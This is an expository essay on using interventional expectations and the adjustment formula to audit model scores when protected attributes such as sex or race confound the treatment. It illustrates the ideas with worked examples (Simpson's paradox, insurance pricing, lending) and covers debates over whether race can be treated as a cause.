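# Interventional Expectations of Model Outcomes: Adjusting for Protected Attributes as Confounders

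## Observing a value and setting it: the causal ideas needed

An interventional expectation is the average outcome a population would have if someone set one variable to the same value for everybody and did not otherwise intervene. Statisticians write it E[O | do(T = t)], where T is the variable, t is the value and O is the outcome. It can differ substantially from the average outcome among people who already have that value. The difference matters for discrimination when a protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which law or policy forbids different treatment) influences both the variable and the outcome.

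Suppose an auditor finds that a lender's model gives higher scores on average to applicants with an unbroken work history, most of whom are men. Part of the gap may come from the work history itself, and part may come from sex, which also influences income, hours and other inputs to the model. The auditor can't separate the two effects by comparing the average scores, even with more data of the same kind.

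*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found disparities at several stages of recruitment, including shortlisting. But the data had no information on qualifications, skills or experience, and 24 percent of records lacked the person's gender. The auditors could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the staff who made decisions, so they reported the disparities only as differences in outcomes, without saying which component caused them. That seems right, though it leaves the agency without much guidance on what to change.

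### Estimand, estimator and estimate

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to learn, stated before anyone chooses a method to estimate it. An *estimator* is the method, and an *estimate* is the number it produces from a particular dataset. The FDA, the US drug regulator, defines these terms similarly in its guidance on clinical trials, where the estimand is a treatment effect. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a study that reports a mean difference of −0.7 between two groups. The estimate is −0.7, the estimator might be a regression, and the estimand describes whose outcomes the study means to compare, and under which treatments.

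Researchers can easily skip the estimand because software will return a number without one. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that quantitative researchers should state the target in terms that exist outside any statistical model. "The coefficient on work history" fails that test because its meaning depends on the other variables in the regression. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) adds that even perfect knowledge of the distribution behind the data does not generally determine the value of a causal target. This matters a great deal for audits, because some causal assumption has to come from outside that distribution.

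The choice of estimand also affects which method looks best. *Best for which estimand?* (2026) found this when comparing methods for studying treatments that change over time, using problems where the true effects were known. A precise method for a related estimand sometimes had a smaller error than a noisy method for the intended one. A small benchmark error therefore doesn't prove that a method estimates the quantity its user wants to know.

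Two estimands can give opposite answers on the same data. In *Simpson's Paradox*, Judea Pearl (2011) gives an example with eighty patients, half of whom took a drug. The table shows how many recovered.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher among patients who took the drug than among those who did not. But if sex is the only thing that influences both drug-taking and recovery, the drug itself lowers the recovery rate by 10 points among both men and women. These two estimands have opposite signs because men recover more often with or without the drug, and 30 of the 40 people who took it were men, compared with 10 of the 40 who did not.

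Both numbers are useful, one for predicting recovery and the other for deciding whether to prescribe the drug. Someone who learns only that a patient took the drug should raise her estimate of the patient's chance of recovery, because the patient is probably a man. That is not a reason to prescribe it. A doctor who confused the two numbers would withhold the drug from every patient whose sex she knew and give it to patients whose sex she did not know, which is absurd. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a theorem that supports this intuition. An action that raises the chance of an event in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Taking a drug meets this condition because it does not change anyone's sex. The lender's auditor faces the same problem, with work history in place of the drug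 and a high score in place of recovery.

### Causal graphs

Comparing within each sex was right because of a causal claim, that sex influences drug-taking and recovery. A causal graph represents such claims by making each variable a node and drawing an arrow from A to B when A directly influences B. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, suggest thinking of the process behind a graph as a computer program that generates a population. Each line computes one variable from its direct causes, called its *parents* in the graph, and an independent random input. Such a program is called a structural causal model.

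The lender's case needs four variables:

- Z, the protected attribute: the applicant's sex.
- T, the treatment: the variable whose value one imagines setting, here work history. The word comes from medicine and implies nothing medical.
- O, the model outcome: the score that the model returns.
- Y, the real outcome: whether the applicant defaults on the loan.

A plausible graph has the arrows Z → T, Z → O, T → O, Z → Y and T → Y. If the model takes sex as an input, Z → O represents the model's direct use of sex. If not, it represents effects through features not shown in the graph, such as income. If a poor score leads to a higher interest rate, which in turn makes default more likely, the graph also needs O → Y.

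Most of what an auditor needs to know about graphs comes from three small shapes.

A *confounder* is a common cause of treatment and outcome, drawn as T ← Z → O. Even if T has no influence on O, people with different values of T will have different average outcomes, because Z is distributed differently among them. Comparing people with the same value of Z removes that distortion, as it did for the drug. Barocas and colleagues mention a medical study in which hormone replacement therapy seemed to reduce cardiovascular disease until researchers identified socioeconomic status as a confounder.

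A *mediator* lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome: T → M → O. The standard example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley in 1973, where sex is the treatment T. The university admitted 44 percent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of 4,321 female applicants, yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. Half of the men applying to those six departments chose the two that admitted at least 60 percent of applicants of each sex, while only 7 percent of the women did. On the natural reading, sex influences the choice of department, and the department influences admission. Comparing men and women within departments then removes part of the effect of sex on admission, rather than a distortion of that effect.

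The estimand determines whether that part should count. The original Berkeley study concluded that admissions committees were fair on the whole and that the bias arose earlier, in women's socialization and education. Barocas and colleagues point out that the data also fit other explanations. Some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly. Or the women who applied to engineering may have been better qualified than the men, in which case equal admission rates could be a sign of discrimination.

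A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, as in T → C ← O. Looking within levels of C can create an association between T and O. Suppose two unrelated diseases, A and B, each affect one in ten people in a town, and a hospital admits exactly those people who have at least one of them. Every patient without disease A has disease B, but only one in ten patients with disease A does. The diseases are therefore strongly associated among the hospital's patients, although they are unrelated in the town. Any data set that has passed through a selection rule carries this risk, including lenders' repayment records, which cover only the applicants they approved. Controlling for every available variable is therefore a poor default, though a common one.

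An analyst also cannot always determine the right graph from the data. Pearl keeps the same drug table but supposes that the two subgroups are patients with different blood pressure after treatment, and that the drug affects blood pressure. Blood pressure is then a mediator, so comparing patients within each level hides one of the ways the drug works. The combined row gives the right answer, which is that the drug helps. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (Lemberger and Oblin, 2020) states that two graphs can generate exactly the same distributions if they connect the same pairs of variables and share the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. The sex and blood-pressure graphs meet this condition, so no amount of data on those three variables could distinguish them.

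Software that tries to infer causal graphs from data has a related problem. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied different causal-discovery procedures to the UCI Adult data set, a common benchmark in fairness research, and the pathways relevant to fairness were visible, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure. An auditor therefore has to defend the graph as an assumption.

### What do(T = t) means

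Given a graph, the intervention do(T = t) is defined as deleting every arrow that points into T, fixing T at t, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. In the program, only the line that computes T changes, and it becomes T := t. T no longer depends on the variables that used to influence it, but the variables it influences receive the new value.

Barocas and colleagues work through a toy population in which half the people exercise. Nobody who exercises is overweight or gets heart disease. Each person who does not exercise has a one-in-three chance of being overweight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of heart disease. The overall rate of heart disease is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, but among overweight people it is 1/3, because none of them exercise. If we make everyone overweight without changing who exercises, the rate of heart disease is still 1/6. In symbols, P(heart disease | overweight)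 = 1/3, while P(heart disease | do(overweight)) = 1/6.

Conditioning on a value selects the people who already have it, whose mix may differ from the population's. Intervening sets the value for everyone. In the drug example, conditioning on the drug leaves 40 patients, three quarters of them men. The intervention gives the drug to all 80, half of them men. Pearl describes this as a change from treatment by choice to treatment by decree. The adjustment formula reweights the results from the first mix to match the second.

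Observing a value and setting it sometimes lead to the same prediction. Lemberger and Oblin give the example of an air pump. Someone who has observed how pressure in a room varies with the pump's speed can predict the pressure that will follow when she sets the speed herself. Nothing in the setup influences both speed and pressure, so the surgery has nothing to remove. Barocas and colleagues define a treatment and an outcome as confounded when the two operations disagree. A randomized trial removes confounding physically, because when a coin toss decides who receives T, no other variable has an arrow into T. Auditors can rarely randomize people's work histories, so they need the graph.

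Many statisticians express the same idea without graphs, using potential outcomes. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains it with a vaccine. Each person i has two outcomes: Y₁(i), whether she would catch the disease with the vaccine, and Y₀(i), whether she would catch it without. Write T(i) = 1 if she gets the vaccine and 0 if she does not. The observed outcome is Y(i) = T(i)Y₁(i) + (1 − T(i))Y₀(i), so we never observe both outcomes for the same person and cannot observe the effect on her, Y₁(i) − Y₀(i). Averages are easier to work with. E[Y | do(T = 1)] is the mean of Y₁(i) over the whole population, whereas E[Y | T = 1] is its mean over only the people who got the vaccine. The difference E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)] is the average treatment effect.

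### The model's output and the event in the world

O and Y need separate letters because an intervention can change one without changing the other. Suppose we train a model on the exercise population to predict heart disease from weight alone. A well-trained model will return 1/3 for an overweight person and 2/15 for anyone else. If we made everyone overweight, every score would become 1/3, but the rate of heart disease would stay at 1/6. So weight has a large effect on O and none on Y. The model has no bug. It learned a real association between weight and heart disease, but in this example weight doesn't cause heart disease.

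Another difference is that the arrows into O start at the model's inputs, which its developer can list, while the arrows into Y depend on how the world works, and people can disagree about them indefinitely.

Many texts use one letter for both kinds of outcome, or swap the letters. Barocas and colleagues write Y for an admissions decision, which is closer to an O. Gabbay, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, call their outcome O, but it is an event in the world, such as a twin's death in the first year or a person's annual wage, and their first equation writes Y for it. The slip is harmless there because the paper deals with only one kind of outcome, but an audit involves both. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests hiring scorers by changing an input and checking whether the decision flips, and it states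 that a flip captures influence inside the model, not causation in the real world. Changing an input also differs from changing the applicant, whose other features might then change too.

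## E[O | do(T)] and the adjustment formula

An auditor who has only observational data can still calculate E[O | do(T = t)] if she can defend a suitable causal graph. The simplest suitable graph has the arrows Z → T, Z → O and T → O, so the protected attribute Z is the only common cause of the treatment T and the model outcome O. The adjustment formula takes the average outcome at T = t within each group of Z, then averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the whole population.

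### From the graph to the formula

The derivation starts from the joint distribution of the three variables. The graph splits it into one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(z, t, o) = P(z) P(t | z) P(o | t, z)

Lower-case letters stand for particular values. Each factor corresponds to one line of the program behind the graph.

Because do(T = t) cuts the arrow from Z to T, the factor P(t | z) drops out:

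P(z, o | do(T = t)) = P(z) P(o | t, z)

Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls this step truncated factorization. It assumes that the intervention leaves P(z) and P(o | t, z) unchanged. Pearl describes the lines of the program as autonomous, meaning that rewriting one doesn't change the others. If a lender gave every applicant an unbroken work history and then retrained its model on the new records, the line that produces the score would change too, and the formula would describe the old model's scores.

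Most auditors want the distribution of O by itself, so they add up over the values of Z:

P(o | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(o | t, z) P(z)

Taking the mean of both sides gives the interventional expectation:

E[O | do(T = t)] = Σ_z E[O | t, z] P(z)

The right-hand side no longer contains "do", and an analyst can estimate every term in it from observational data. If Z is continuous, as age is, an integral replaces the sum.

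For comparison, the average among people who already have T = t is

E[O | t] = Σ_z E[O | t, z] P(z | t)

The two expressions use the same group averages and differ only in the weights, which are P(z | t) here and P(z) under the intervention. (Dropping P(t | z) from the joint distribution is the same as dividing by it, which is why some estimators weight each record by 1/P(t | z).)

### A worked example

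*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a health insurer. Its table gives the number of claims and the exposure (the amount of insurance cover in force). For simplicity, we can treat each unit of exposure as one person.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 claims, 133 people (0.241) | 4 claims, 24 people (0.167) | 36 claims, 157 people (0.229) |
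| Non-smokers | 28 claims, 131 people (0.214) | 48 claims, 301 people (0.159) | 76 claims, 432 people (0.176) |

Suppose the insurer's model scores each customer at the claim rate for their sex and smoking status, so O is 0.241 for a woman who smokes. The average score is then 0.229 among smokers and 0.176 among non-smokers, a gap of 0.053.

Much of this gap comes from sex. Women have higher rates than men whether or not they smoke, and they make up 85 percent of the smokers but only 30 percent of the non-smokers. The adjustment formula gives women the same weight in both rows, which is their share of all customers, 264 out of 589 or 44.8 percent:

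- Smokers: 0.241 × 0.448 + 0.167 × 0.552 = 0.200
- Non-smokers: 0.214 × 0.448 + 0.159 × 0.552 = 0.184

The gap falls to 0.016, less than a third of the observed one.

The three-arrow graph holds by construction for this model's output, because sex and smoking are its only inputs. If the auditor wants the effect of smoking on real claims (Y), the arithmetic is the same, but the graph is much harder to defend because other factors, such as income, might influence both smoking and health.

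The adjusted gap is also sensitive to small changes in the data. The 24 men who smoke are 15 percent of the smokers, but they receive 55 percent of the weight in the adjusted rate. If they had made three claims instead of four, the adjusted rate for smokers would have been 0.177, below the 0.184 for non-smokers, and smoking would have seemed to lower the rate. The unadjusted rate for smokers would have moved only from 0.229 to 0.223. The formula is exact for the true distribution, but an estimate from a few dozen people can still be imprecise.

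### One distribution, many summaries

The adjustment formula gives the whole distribution P(O | do(T = t)), often called the deconfounded distribution, and the expectation is one summary of it. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defined a causal effect as a function that assigns a probability distribution over the outcome to each value of the treatment. His later survey lists the difference in means, the ratio of means and the variance as quantities one can compute from these distributions.

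In the insurer's case, each distribution has two points. If everyone smoked, 44.8 percent of customers would have a score of 0.241 and the rest 0.167. If nobody smoked, the same 44.8 percent would have a score of 0.214 and the rest 0.159.

Suppose the insurer adds a surcharge to any score above 0.20. Among actual customers, 85 percent of smokers and 30 percent of non-smokers pay it. Under the interventions, 44.8 percent would pay it in both cases, because every woman scores above the threshold and every man below it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking therefore has no effect on how many people pay the surcharge, although it raises the average score by 0.016. The mean would mislead an auditor who cares about surcharges, so the statement of the estimand should specify which summary is used.

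### The confounding gap

Subtracting the interventional expectation from the observed average gives a formula for the amount of confounding at each value of T:

E[O | t] − E[O | do(T = t)] = Σ_z E[O | t, z] (P(z | t) − P(z))

The gap is 0.229 − 0.200 = 0.029 for smokers and 0.176 − 0.184 = −0.008 for non-smokers. The observed difference of 0.053 is therefore 0.016 from smoking plus 0.037 from the difference in sex mix.

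When Z has two values, the sum reduces to a single product. For smokers, it is women's average score minus men's (0.074), multiplied by women's share of smokers minus their share of all customers (0.399). The gap is zero only if women and men who smoke have the same average score, or if women make up the same share of smokers as of all customers, as they would in a randomized trial.

With three or more groups, the terms can also cancel. Suppose people with T = t have average scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in three age bands, which hold 30, 40 and 30 percent of the population. If the shares among people with T = t are 20, 60 and 20 percent, the observed and adjusted averages are both 0.20. The age distributions still differ, since the middle band holds 60 percent of people with T = t but 40 percent of the population. A zero gap between the averages therefore doesn't prove that T and O are unconfounded.

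The sum equals the covariance, across the population, between E[O | t, Z] and P(t | Z), divided by P(t), which makes its sign easier to predict. The observed average is too high when the groups that score highest at T = t are also those in which T = t is most common. In the table, women score higher and smoke more. Lindholm and colleagues point out that the bias would reverse if women smoked less than men. Ignoring sex would then understate the effect of smoking, because the smokers would mostly be men, who claim less for other reasons.

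### Whose average it is

The effect of smoking on the score is 0.027 among women (0.241 − 0.214) and 0.007 among men (0.167 − 0.159, subtracted before rounding). An average effect weights these two numbers, and the right weights depend on the population the question is about.

| Population | Share of women | Average effect of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 45% | 0.016 |
| Smokers | 85% | 0.024 |
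| Non-smokers | 30% | 0.013 |
| Women | 100% | 0.027 |
| Men | 0% | 0.007 |

E[O | do(T = t)] averages over the whole population, and the difference between its two values is 0.016. If all smokers stopped, their scores would fall by 0.024 on average, which is called the average treatment effect on the treated. The effect on the untreated, 0.013, is the average rise in non-smokers' scores if they all started smoking. These effects are equally correct, but an audit that reports one without naming the population is hard to interpret.

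The observed gap of 0.053 is larger than the effect in either sex, so it cannot be the average effect in any population of women and men. The two groups it compares have different proportions of women and men.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, write all these averages in a common form using the propensity score e(z), the probability that someone in group z has the treatment. Here it is 50 percent (133/264) for women and 7 percent (24/325) for men. The average over the whole population weights each group's effect by the group's size. Multiplying those weights by e(z) gives the average over the treated, and multiplying them by 1 − e(z) gives the average over the untreated.

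If the effect is the same in every group, as in Pearl's drug example, the population makes no difference.

"Everyone" also needs a definition, since it could mean the insurer's customers, the people who applied, or all adults in the country. With equal numbers of women and men, the adjusted rates in the table would be 0.204 and 0.187, a gap of 0.017. The change is small because the insurer's sex mix was already close to even. Lindholm and colleagues allow an insurer to use other weights when it builds a price, for reasons such as collecting enough revenue, but only a population's actual group shares give its interventional expectation.

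### The conditions, step by step

A second derivation, in terms of potential outcomes, shows where each condition enters. Write O_t for a person's potential outcome at T = t. Its mean over the population is E[O | do(T = t)], and

1. E[O_t] = Σ_z E[O_t | z] P(z)
2. E[O_t] = Σ_z E[O_t | T = t, z] P(z)
3. E[O_t] = Σ_z E[O | T = t, z] P(z)

Line 1 is a rule of probability and needs no causal assumption. Line 2 replaces everyone in group z with the members who actually have T = t. This requires exchangeability and overlap, which many authors call positivity, as *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) explains. Exchangeability means that, within a group, people with and without T = t would have the same average outcome if all of them had T = t. Line 3 replaces the outcome under the intervention with the recorded outcome, which is valid only if the intervention is well defined.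 *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (2026) applies the same steps to the whole distribution instead of the mean.

**Overlap** requires every value of T under study to occur in every group of Z that exists in the population. Lindholm and colleagues give an example where this fails, in which an insurer uses education as a feature and one category is a degree from a girls' college. The formula for E[O | do(T = girls' college)] multiplies the average outcome of men with such a degree by men's share of the population. There are no such men, so the average is undefined.

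A fitted model can hide this problem, because it will usually return a number for a man with a girls' college degree even though no data support it. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, gives a similar warning about regression. In his invented example, researchers study a prenatal programme that only tertiary (specialist) hospitals adopted, and it made no difference there. A regression that adjusts for hospital type would report an effect of zero, and a reader would naturally apply that to all hospitals, although the data contain no information about the programme's effect in the others.

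The auditor has a few options, each of which changes either the question or the assumptions. She can restrict the population to women, for whom the average exists. That works for the girls' college, but if the data also include a boys' college, no choice of women, men or both will work for every category. She can drop education or merge its categories. Or she can fill in the missing cell by assuming, for example, that the ratio between women's and men's costs is the same whichever college they attended. Lindholm and colleagues note that nobody could check this assumption, since the comparison group doesn't exist.

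Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, prove a general condition under which such extra assumptions are enough to determine the average effect from the data. The condition can hold even when a strict cutoff decides who receives the treatment, so that treated and untreated people never have the same score. In that case, assumptions about the distribution of outcomes replace the overlap assumption.

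Liu and colleagues distinguish structural failures of overlap, like the girls' college, from random ones. If the 24 men who smoke had happened not to buy insurance that year, more data would eventually have filled the empty cell, but it will never produce a male graduate of a girls' college. Empty cells matter only for groups in the population, however, so an insurer that covers only women needs no data on men.

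**The intervention must be well defined.** The recorded outcome for people with T = t must equal the outcome they would have had if someone had set T to t, a condition statisticians call consistency. Labrecque points out that hospitals recorded as using the prenatal programme may have skipped parts of it or started late, so their results may not match those of the programme as designed. The comparison condition has the same problem if hospitals without the programme differ in their standards of care.

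"Non-smoker" could likewise mean someone who has never smoked or someone who quit last month, and the two probably have different health costs. Work history is even more ambiguous. One could remove an employment gap by preventing a layoff or by cancelling a parental leave, and these interventions would change other things about the applicant in different ways. The condition is easier to meet when T is only an entry in the model's input, because the model produces the same score however the entry came about.

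Labrecque adds accurate measurement as a separate condition. In his example the programme reduces deaths from 2.6 to 2.3 per 1,000 births, a difference of 0.3. If the records misclassify 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group, the difference shrinks to 0.18. If hospitals also record some newborn deaths as stillbirths, 5 percent of them in programme hospitals and 10 percent elsewhere, it shrinks to 0.09. Smokers have a financial reason to tell an insurer that they don't smoke, so an estimate of smoking's effect on real claims would probably suffer from misclassification too.

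**The back-door criterion.** Exchangeability is the hardest condition to judge, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed, and no data set can test it directly. Pearl's 1995 paper replaced it with a test that an analyst can apply to a graph. A set of variables is sufficient for adjustment if

- no variable in the set is an effect of T, direct or indirect; and
- the set blocks every path between T and O that begins with an arrow into T.

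Pearl calls the paths in the second condition back-door paths because they begin with an arrow into T. A set of variables blocks a path if it includes a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set includes neither that collider nor any of its effects.

In the three-arrow graph, the only back-door path is T ← Z → O. Adjusting for Z blocks this path because Z is not a collider on it, and smoking does not change anyone's sex, so both conditions hold. If the customer's region also influenced smoking and the model used region as an input, there would be a second back-door path, T ← region → O. Adjusting for sex alone would leave that path open, so the auditor would have to average over combinations of sex and region.

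The set of all parents of T satisfies the back-door criterion whatever the rest of the graph looks like, and Hardt and Recht give the adjustment formula in a general form that averages over this set. For a treatment like work history, the parents might include health, childcare and the local job market, and few lenders record all of those. The back-door criterion is useful because it often permits adjusting for a different or smaller set.

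It also shows why adding a confounder can fail to help. In one of Pearl's graphs, a variable Z₃ influences both treatment and outcome, so every sufficient set must include it. But Z₃ is also a common effect of Z₁ and Z₂, one of which influences the treatment by another route while the other influences the outcome. Adjusting for Z₃ alone blocks some paths but opens a new one through Z₁ and Z₂, so the analyst must also adjust for another variable on that path.

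The formula can be computed from any three columns of data, so a wrong result may go unnoticed. Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, confirm that the formula is right for the three-arrow graph and then apply it to a graph in which it is wrong. In the second graph, the treatment raises the outcome through a mediator, and C is a common effect of treatment and outcome. All the variables are normally distributed. Setting the treatment to 1 gives the outcome a true mean of 1, but the formula with C in place of Z gives −1/3. Both means are 0 when the treatment is 0, so an analyst who mistook C for a confounder would conclude that a beneficial treatment was harmful.

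## When a protected attribute is a confounder and when it plays another role

The adjustment formula gives the right answer when the protected attribute Z is a common cause of T and O, but it can make an estimate worse when Z has another role in the causal graph. Race can have at least five roles in an audit, depending on the auditor's question as well as the facts.

### One attribute in five roles

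Race is a *common cause* when it influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of estimating how sending police to a neighbourhood changes the number of arrests recorded there. A neighbourhood's racial make-up has influenced whether police patrol it, and can also influence how many people they arrest there. Comparing patrolled and unpatrolled neighbourhoods with the same majority race, then averaging the differences over all neighbourhoods, removes the confounding, provided nothing else influences both patrols and arrests.

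Race is the *treatment* when the auditor asks how much race itself changes a score. She can't adjust for race, because the treatment doesn't vary among people of the same race. Race usually influences income and education, so adjusting for them would remove part of the effect. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* calls this overcontrolling, but says that socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder because of earlier social and historical processes.

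Perceived race can be a *mediator*. Suppose a recruiter rates job applications and a hiring model returns her rating as its score. She perceives 90 percent of applicants with one name as Black, and 10 percent of applicants with another. If she gives 5 points to applicants she perceives as Black and 6 to those she perceives as white, the first name averages 5.1 points and the second 5.9, so changing the name changes the average score by 0.8. Adjusting for perceived race would give an effect of zero, because the name makes no difference among applicants whom she perceives as the same race. An auditor might then conclude that names don't matter, even though they affect the score through perceived race, the route that most concerns discrimination law.

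Race is an *effect modifier* when the treatment has different effects in different racial groups. Suppose an auditor adds an employment gap to a random half of a lender's test applications, and the gap lowers the score by 12 points for Black applicants and 4 points for white applicants. Race isn't a confounder in this test because the auditor chose at random which applications got the gap. If a quarter of the applicants are Black, the average effect is 6 points with or without adjustment. But the average doesn't show the difference between the groups, which the auditor probably cares about, so she should report both group effects too. An attribute can also be both a confounder and an effect modifier, as sex was in the insurer's data.

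Race can also influence who enters the data. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes police who stop people of one race more readily to look for drugs. Data from those stops can suggest that people of that race carry drugs more often, and police can then cite the data to justify more stops.

Adjusting for race does not repair this kind of data. Consider 400 loan applicants, half of them Black and half white. In each group, 50 people have both savings and an unbroken work history, 50 have only savings, 50 have only the unbroken history, and 50 have neither. People with savings repay 90 percent of the time and everyone else 70 percent, whatever their work history, so work history has no effect on repayment (Y). The lender approves every white applicant but turns down Black applicants who have neither savings nor an unbroken history. The repayment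 records then look like this:

| Approved applicants | Unbroken history | Broken history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80 of 100 repaid (80%) | 80 of 100 repaid (80%) |
| Black | 80 of 100 repaid (80%) | 45 of 50 repaid (90%) |
| Both | 160 of 200 repaid (80%) | 125 of 150 repaid (83%) |

Every approved Black applicant with a broken history has savings, so this group repays unusually often. Without adjustment, an unbroken history seems to lower the repayment rate by 3 points. Adjusting for race, with the two racial groups weighted equally, as they were among applicants, increases the false effect to 5 points. Comparing people with the same savings would show that work history makes no difference.

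*Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) gives the usual rule, which is generally to adjust for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. The rule is good, but an auditor can't apply it to a column labelled "race" before deciding what T, O and the population are.

### Averaging over race and changing race

E[O | do(T = t)] sets the treatment and leaves everyone's protected attribute alone. E[O | do(Z = z)] sets the protected attribute and lets the treatment respond. In the three-arrow graph,

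E[O | do(Z = z)] = Σ_t E[O | t, z] P(t | z)

Nothing in that graph points into Z, so this equals the plain average E[O | z]. In the insurer's data, the average score is 0.227 for women (60/264) and 0.160 for men (52/325). If the graph is right, the effect of sex on the score is 0.067, while the effect of smoking was only 0.016. The effect of sex includes a part that runs through smoking, because women in the data smoke more. (Analysts often split gaps between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts.)

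Madras and colleagues built a model that estimates both kinds of effect. In their graph, a protected attribute such as race and a hidden factor are independent, and each affects the recorded features, the treatment and the outcome. The treatment also affects the outcome. A simpler extension of earlier work would have treated race as another recorded feature, making it a clue to the hidden factor but not a cause of the treatment. With race as a confounder, the model can estimate the effect of the treatment on the outcome and the effects of race on both the treatment and the outcome. The effect of race on the treatment measures how much past decisions depended on race.

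"Interventional Expectations of Model Outcomes: Adjusting for Protected Attributes as Confounders" tests its model on records from a US programme that gave child care and home visits to premature infants with low birth weight. The protected attribute is the mother's race, coded as White or non-White. The paper simulates the treatments and outcomes, because nobody can observe the same family with a different race, and hides the child's birth weight from the models. It reports better estimates than those from non-causal models or from a causal model that did not treat race as a confounder. Because the simulation was designed so that race influenced treatments and outcomes, the test is evidence that the method works when its causal graph is right, but it can't show that race is a confounder in a real programme.

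Two of the three effects require an intervention on race, and many statisticians think that no such intervention is defined.

### The manipulability argument

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the best-known version of this view, usually summarized as "no causation without manipulation". His argument has three premises:

1. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between her outcome with the treatment and her own outcome without it.
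2. This difference is defined only if she could, at least in principle, have been in either condition.
3. Race is an attribute of a person. It could change only if she changed in some way, and she would then no longer be the same unit of study.

It follows that nobody has one outcome for each race, so "the effect of race" is undefined.

The second premise requires only an experiment that we can conceive of, even if nobody could carry it out. Holland accepts "She did well on the exam because she was coached by her teacher" as causal. He thinks "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" means only that women do better on the exam than men, in some sense.

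Some researchers reject the argument. Madras and colleagues side with Marini and Singer, who argued in 1988 that a person's internal attributes can be causes, just as things done to her from outside can. According to *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), Pearl holds that researchers can apply do() to any variable, even one that nobody could manipulate. The notation does allow this, but an auditor can't tell from it what event in the world the calculation describes.

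Holland's argument hardly affects the confounder role, because E[O | do(T = t)] only involves setting T. The derivation from potential outcomes used each person's outcome at T = t and did not use her outcome under another race. Race only sorted people into groups, and Holland does not object to describing people by their attributes. A statistician who accepts his premises can still adjust for race. She would say that race is associated with T and O, without claiming that it causes them.

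The argument is a bigger problem for T. Holland doubts that studying for an exam can be a cause in his sense, because it is voluntary and it's unclear how one would expose somebody to it. He also finds it hard to see scholastic achievement as a treatment. By that standard, it is also doubtful that an applicant's work history can be a cause, though this doubt doesn't apply to an entry in a model's input.

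### Replies that change the question

Several researchers accept Holland's standard but replace the intervention on race with one that is easier to imagine. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) wanted to interpret regressions on race causally without supposing that anyone could alter race. They consider interventions on related variables, such as socioeconomic status. For example, an analyst could ask how much of a racial gap in credit scores would remain if Black and white children grew up with the same distribution of family income. They stress that the meaning of the race coefficient depends on whether the analyst controls for socioeconomic status early or later in life. Their approach gives a well-defined quantity that is useful for policy, but it doesn't explain the gap that remains.

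Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, instead replace race with perceived race, so the treatment happens when a decision-maker first perceives someone's race. We can imagine the same juror perceiving a defendant differently, which satisfies Holland's second premise. An analyst can also adjust for the defendant's criminal record and income with less risk of overcontrol, because they were settled before the juror saw him. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, considers actual race poorly defined in some situations.

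The approach works best for a specific decision-maker. *Causation and Manipulation, V*, a blog post about the same idea, gives as examples a jury in a death penalty case and a firm facing a discrimination lawsuit. The approach fails for "the public" or for all employers in the United States, because there is no clear moment when they perceive somebody's race.

A Black applicant's work history reflects decisions by many employers, teachers and officials over decades, so there is no single moment of treatment. Defining race as perceived race therefore gives a clear meaning to the arrow from race to one decision, but not to the arrow from race to work history.

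Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, offer a third option, treating race as a collection of elements and studying the ones that researchers can manipulate, which might include a name or a neighbourhood. Each estimate describes one element, and it isn't obvious how to combine the estimates into an effect of race.

### The constructivist objection

All these replies allow us to separate race from things like neighbourhood, schooling and criminal record. Some philosophers and social scientists think this separation is a mistake about what race is.

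In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) examine modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism that could be altered without disturbing the others. Drawing an arrow from sex to choice of department therefore means assuming that sex exists apart from the social arrangements that steer women towards some subjects, and would keep its meaning without them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex, as a social status, partly consists in such arrangements, and they criticise graphs that include race on the same grounds. Having a king is part of what it means for a country to be a monarchy, not a cause of its being one. Similarly, living in a segregated neighbourhood, attending its schools and being treated in certain ways by others may be part of what it is to be Black in the United States, not effects of it.

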